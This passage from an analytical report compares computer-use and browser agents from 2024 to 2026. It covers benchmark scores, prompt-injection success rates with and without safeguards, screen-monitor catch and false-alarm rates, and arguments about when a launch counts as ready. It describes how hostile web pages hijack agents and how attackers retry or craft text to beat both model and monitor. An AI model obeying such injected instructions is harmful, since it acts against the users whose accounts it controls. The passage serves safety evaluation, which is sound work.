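| Jan 2025 | Operator's model, OpenAI's own test | Original | 38.1% |
| Jul 2025 | OpenAI's developer model, 50 actions | Verified | 31.3% |
| Jul 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, 50 actions | Verified | 43.9% |
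| Oct 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 100 actions | Verified | 62.9% |
| Aug 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 100 actions | Verified | 86.0% |
| For comparison | People | Original | 72.4% |

Some of OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities also show what Operator had trouble with. It completed the first steps of ordering DNA from a supplier's website in all ten attempts. When asked for the first 60 letters of the Ebola virus's genome, it reached the right page every time but never gave the right answer, because it misread or miscounted the letters. It created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for the older GPT-4o. Operator almost always read long codes off the screen instead of copying and pasting them. Customers could have had the same problem with booking references or account numbers.

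OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT agent focused on research and office work. The agent scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and 45.5% on a test of spreadsheet editing, where Microsoft's Copilot in Excel scored 20.0%. Neither result can be compared with Operator's 38.1%, because the tasks are different and the new agent could run code.

Google's developer model had no desktop score. Google DeepMind reported that it was more than 70% accurate on Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on real websites, and took about 225 seconds a task. That is respectable for a tool that a programmer will supervise and test, but shoppers might be less satisfied with one that takes nearly four minutes a task and fails more than a quarter of the time.

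By the end of 2025, the best systems had caught up with people on OSWorld. On 11 December, 415 days after Anthropic's launch, an agent from Simular scored 72.6%. It combined two models and chose among ten attempts at each task. By August 2026, the best agent had reached 90.2%, so the benchmark could no longer separate the leading systems well.

OSWorld's successor is much harder. Its tasks take an agent more than 250 steps on average, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), compared with fewer than 30 in the original, and most involve at least two applications or services. The extra length matters because each step is another chance to fail. An agent that makes a fatal mistake on 2% of its steps will finish a 12-step purchase 78% of the time, but a 250-step project less than 1% of the time. To finish half of such projects, it could make only one fatal mistake in about 360 steps. Real agents correct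 some of their errors, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but it explains why success on short errands is weak evidence of success on longer work.

According to Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, the new benchmark has two scores: the share of tasks completed in full, and a partial score based on an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. In Steel.dev's listing from September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had a partial score of 77.9% but completed only 41.7% of tasks in full, so it earned an average of about 62% of the credit on the tasks it failed. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI called the state of the art in computer use at its launch, had a partial score of 72.6% on a subset of the tasks. The two runs used different settings, so the gap between their scores means little.

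The agents of 2024 and early 2025 were not ready to do a person's computer work unsupervised. Most users did not need this, however, and OpenAI wrote that Operator did best on short, repeatable tasks. For those tasks, the more pressing concern was whether a malicious web page could take control of the agent.

### Operator's resistance to prompt injection

OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injections that had worked on earlier versions of its model. With no protection, 62% of them succeeded. Instructions to beware of such attacks cut that to 47%, and further training cut it to 23%, or about seven of the 31. OpenAI's staff reviewed the remaining failures and judged only one truly concerning.

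It's hard to say whether 23% was high or low. With so few scenarios, chance could easily have moved the figure by ten points or more. OpenAI had picked attacks known to work on its earlier models, which made the test harsher than a random sample of hostile pages. But it knew about these attacks while improving the model, and a new attacker would try something else.

Operator's second defence was a monitor that watched the screen. It caught 76 of 77 attacks from OpenAI's testing sessions, or 99%, up from 79% before OpenAI spent a day improving it. If attacks that fooled the model were no more likely than others to get past the monitor, the model and monitor together would let through about 0.3% of attacks. That assumption is generous, because a skilled attacker would look for text that beats both.

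The monitor also wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. At that rate, a task of a dozen screens has roughly a 4% chance of a needless pause, which most users would tolerate. But real attacks are rare. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, a user would see about 34 false alarms for each real one, and might well learn to click past them. OpenAI reported that 90% of the monitor's alarms were genuine (its precision), but the test set was full of attacks, and the figure would be far lower in ordinary browsing.

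### Anthropic's figures for the browser

Anthropic gave no success rate for prompt-injection attacks when it released computer use in October 2024. When it announced the Claude for Chrome pilot in August 2025, it reported that 23.6% of its test attacks had succeeded before it added defences and 11.2% afterwards. Anthropic released the version with defences to a thousand people.

In November 2025, as it opened the extension to every Max subscriber, Anthropic compared the pilot's safeguards with new ones. It used an automated attacker that could combine known techniques and try 100 times in each test environment. Against Claude Sonnet 4, a model from before the pilot, 13.8% of the attacks succeeded with no safeguards, 10.7% with the pilot's safeguards and 2.0% with the new ones. The pilot's safeguards stopped fewer than a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while the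 new ones stopped about 85%. The rate was slightly lower, at 1.4%, for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released that day.

This is the best available measure of how much extra time improved safety, since the model and the attacker were the same throughout. The rate fell from 10.7% to 2.0% in 90 days, halving about every 37 days, which is very close to the 35 days assumed for illustration in the delay-cost model. The match is partly luck, and Anthropic may have improved faster because the pilot was running. Still, the fall suggests that a delay of a month or two could make a real difference to the safety of a browser agent in 2025.

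Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, reports tests of new attacks that professional testers wrote for 129 web environments. Anthropic made ten attempts in each environment. With extended thinking on, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. At least one attempt succeeded in 62.8% of the environments without safeguards and in five environments (3.9%) with safeguards.

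Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported a rate of 3.70% without safeguards. With the company's strongest protections, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 environments. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted this result with OpenAI's much more pessimistic view of the problem. The result is impressive, but the testers had developed their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. An attacker who spent a few weeks on Opus 5 itself might find a weakness the testers had missed.

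### Why the rates can't be ranked

| Agent or model | Published | Attacks used | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Jan 2025 | 31 that had fooled earlier versions | 62% | 23% |
| Claude for Chrome | Aug 2025 | 123 tests in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Claude for Chrome with Sonnet 4 | Nov 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 tries per environment | 13.8% | 2.0% |
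| Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser | May 2026 | Professional testers, 129 environments | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 in a browser | Jul 2026 | Professional testers, 129 environments | 3.70% | 0% |

The rates in this table come from different tests, so they do not show that Claude for Chrome was twice as safe as Operator, or that Opus 4.8 was a step backwards from Sonnet 4. Anthropic wrote the harder test because almost no attacks had succeeded against Opus 4.8 on the previous one, and nearly a third succeeded on the new one.

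How well a model resists attacks also depends on the software it is using. Safeguards almost eliminated successful attacks on Opus 4.8 in the browser, but when the model controlled a whole desktop, they only reduced the success rate of a single attempt from 7.14% to 5.11%. An attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded in eight of 14 desktop scenarios, one more than without safeguards, a difference Anthropic attributed to chance. VentureBeat describes an even wider gap for Claude Opus 4.6. No attack succeeded in a coding test, but 78.6% of persistent attackers succeeded when the model worked through a screen.

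Rates also depend on which protections are switched on. Opus 4.8's own system card reports a rate of 0.5% with safeguards, but the Opus 5 card reports 0.08% for Opus 4.8 in the same 129 environments because Anthropic used stronger protections. A rate per attempt can also make an agent look much safer than a rate per scenario, since someone who can plant text on a web page can usually try more than once.

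Gray Swan, a security company, has come closest to a fair comparison by working with several developers and government institutes on a common set of 28 scenarios. Anthropic published results in July 2026. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini's result isn't comparable, because testers had developed some of the attacks against that model. These figures make it likely that Claude was the most resistant of the three companies' models in mid-2026, but they don't show how resistant the agents on sale a year earlier were.

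For several of the earlier launches, the companies published no rate at all. Google DeepMind gave none in its post announcing Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, and OpenAI gave none in its long December account of how it was defending Atlas. The lack of a figure shouldn't count in a product's favour, because a company can avoid criticism by not publishing a poor one.

### What the companies admitted

The developers' own statements are consistent with this. In January 2025, OpenAI called resistance to such attacks "an open research problem" and expected people to devise new ones after Operator's release. In November, Anthropic announced its improved rates but wrote in the same post that prompt injection was still far from solved.

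OpenAI admitted in a post on 22 December 2025 that prompt injection would probably never be fully solved, and said it expected to keep working on the problem for years. It advised people to use Atlas in logged-out mode when they could, and to avoid broad instructions such as asking the agent to handle their email as it saw fit.

The post also says that OpenAI had just updated Atlas because its automated attacker had found a new class of successful attacks, including methods that its human testers and outside researchers had not reported. Atlas had been available for 62 days. OpenAI had probably released the browser with these flaws after missing them in testing, though they could have arisen after launch. It said it was finding new attacks before they appeared in the wild, so the flaws may have harmed nobody.

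Several security researchers publicly demonstrated weaknesses in OpenAI's Atlas browser after its release (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

### Whether people kept using them

ChatGPT agent at first had four million weekly paying users, about 11% of the 35 million paying subscribers who used ChatGPT each week, according to The Information. That number later fell to under one million. OpenAI also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

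The agent missed an internal goal of reaching 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users. If that meant all 680 million weekly users, the goal was 68 million, almost twice the number of people who paid for ChatGPT, so OpenAI must have planned to offer the agent far more widely. If it meant only paying users, the agent met the goal at its peak and then lost most of its users. All these user figures come from one person with knowledge of the project.

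That person attributed the decline to people who didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose browser agent. This problem is distinct from unreliability but hard to separate from it, because people learn what a tool is good for by trying it, and someone whose first two tasks fail may not try a third. Slowness and frequent requests for permission could also have discouraged people. Some decline was inevitable as well, since many subscribers will try any new feature once.

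Weak demand is therefore fairly good evidence that the agent wasn't ready for regular use, but poor evidence that it was unsafe. If fear of attacks had driven people away, they would probably have avoided the agent at launch too, when the warnings were most prominent.

If three-quarters of an agent's users leave within months anyway, OpenAI would have lost less by delaying the launch a few weeks than it probably believed. It couldn't have known this in July, but it had some idea by October, when it put an agent into Atlas.

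### What should count as ready

Anyone who calls these launches premature needs a standard that companies could meet. If an agent had to resist every attack before release, no company could ever release one. The same rule would have kept email and web browsers off the market, and people are allowed to have bank accounts even though they fall for fraud too.

A company can release an agent to a small number of people first, as OpenAI did with Operator, explicitly so that it could watch how they used it before a wider release. This also limits the number of successful prompt injection attacks, and the size of the audience can easily matter more than the rate at which those attacks succeed. Suppose one user in 1,000 meets a hostile page each week. In a pilot with 1,000 users and Claude for Chrome's original success rate of 11.2%, an attack would succeed about once every nine weeks. With four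 million users, there would be about 450 successful attacks a week, or about 20 if the developer cut the rate to 0.5%.

However, a company learns little about real attackers from a pilot. They have no reason to write hostile pages for 1,000 people, and at the rate assumed above the whole group would meet only one such page a week. Pilots are much better at revealing ordinary mistakes. If each of those 1,000 people gave an agent ten tasks a week, and it made serious errors at the rate OpenAI estimated for Operator with confirmations, the company would have about 50 to study every week. A pilot with few problems is therefore good evidence that an agent can handle its users' tasks, but it is weak evidence that the agent will withstand attacks once it becomes popular, and to test that a company needs to pay people to attack it.

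A company can also limit what the agent can access, which is more achievable than making it resist every attack. OpenAI could have launched Atlas with only the logged-out mode and added access to users' accounts later. That would have removed much of the agent's appeal, but also most of what an attacker could steal. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that it is reasonable to doubt whether the trade-off makes sense for everyday users until there are clearer limits on what such systems may do and whose instructions they follow.

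Mariner, Operator and Claude for Chrome were unreliable or easily fooled, but few people could use them, and their developers widened access in stages. Anthropic released Claude's computer use to every developer at once, but it was the least capable of the agents, and customers had to build software around it before it could do any damage. The case for releasing Atlas was the weakest, because OpenAI offered its agent to Plus, Pro and Business subscribers with Macs on the first day, let it work in their logged-in accounts, and published no success rate for prompt injections that would have helped them judge the risk.

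None of the companies published a minimum test score for release, so each could call its product ready at almost any point over several months. The test results can't explain why a company chose one week rather than another.
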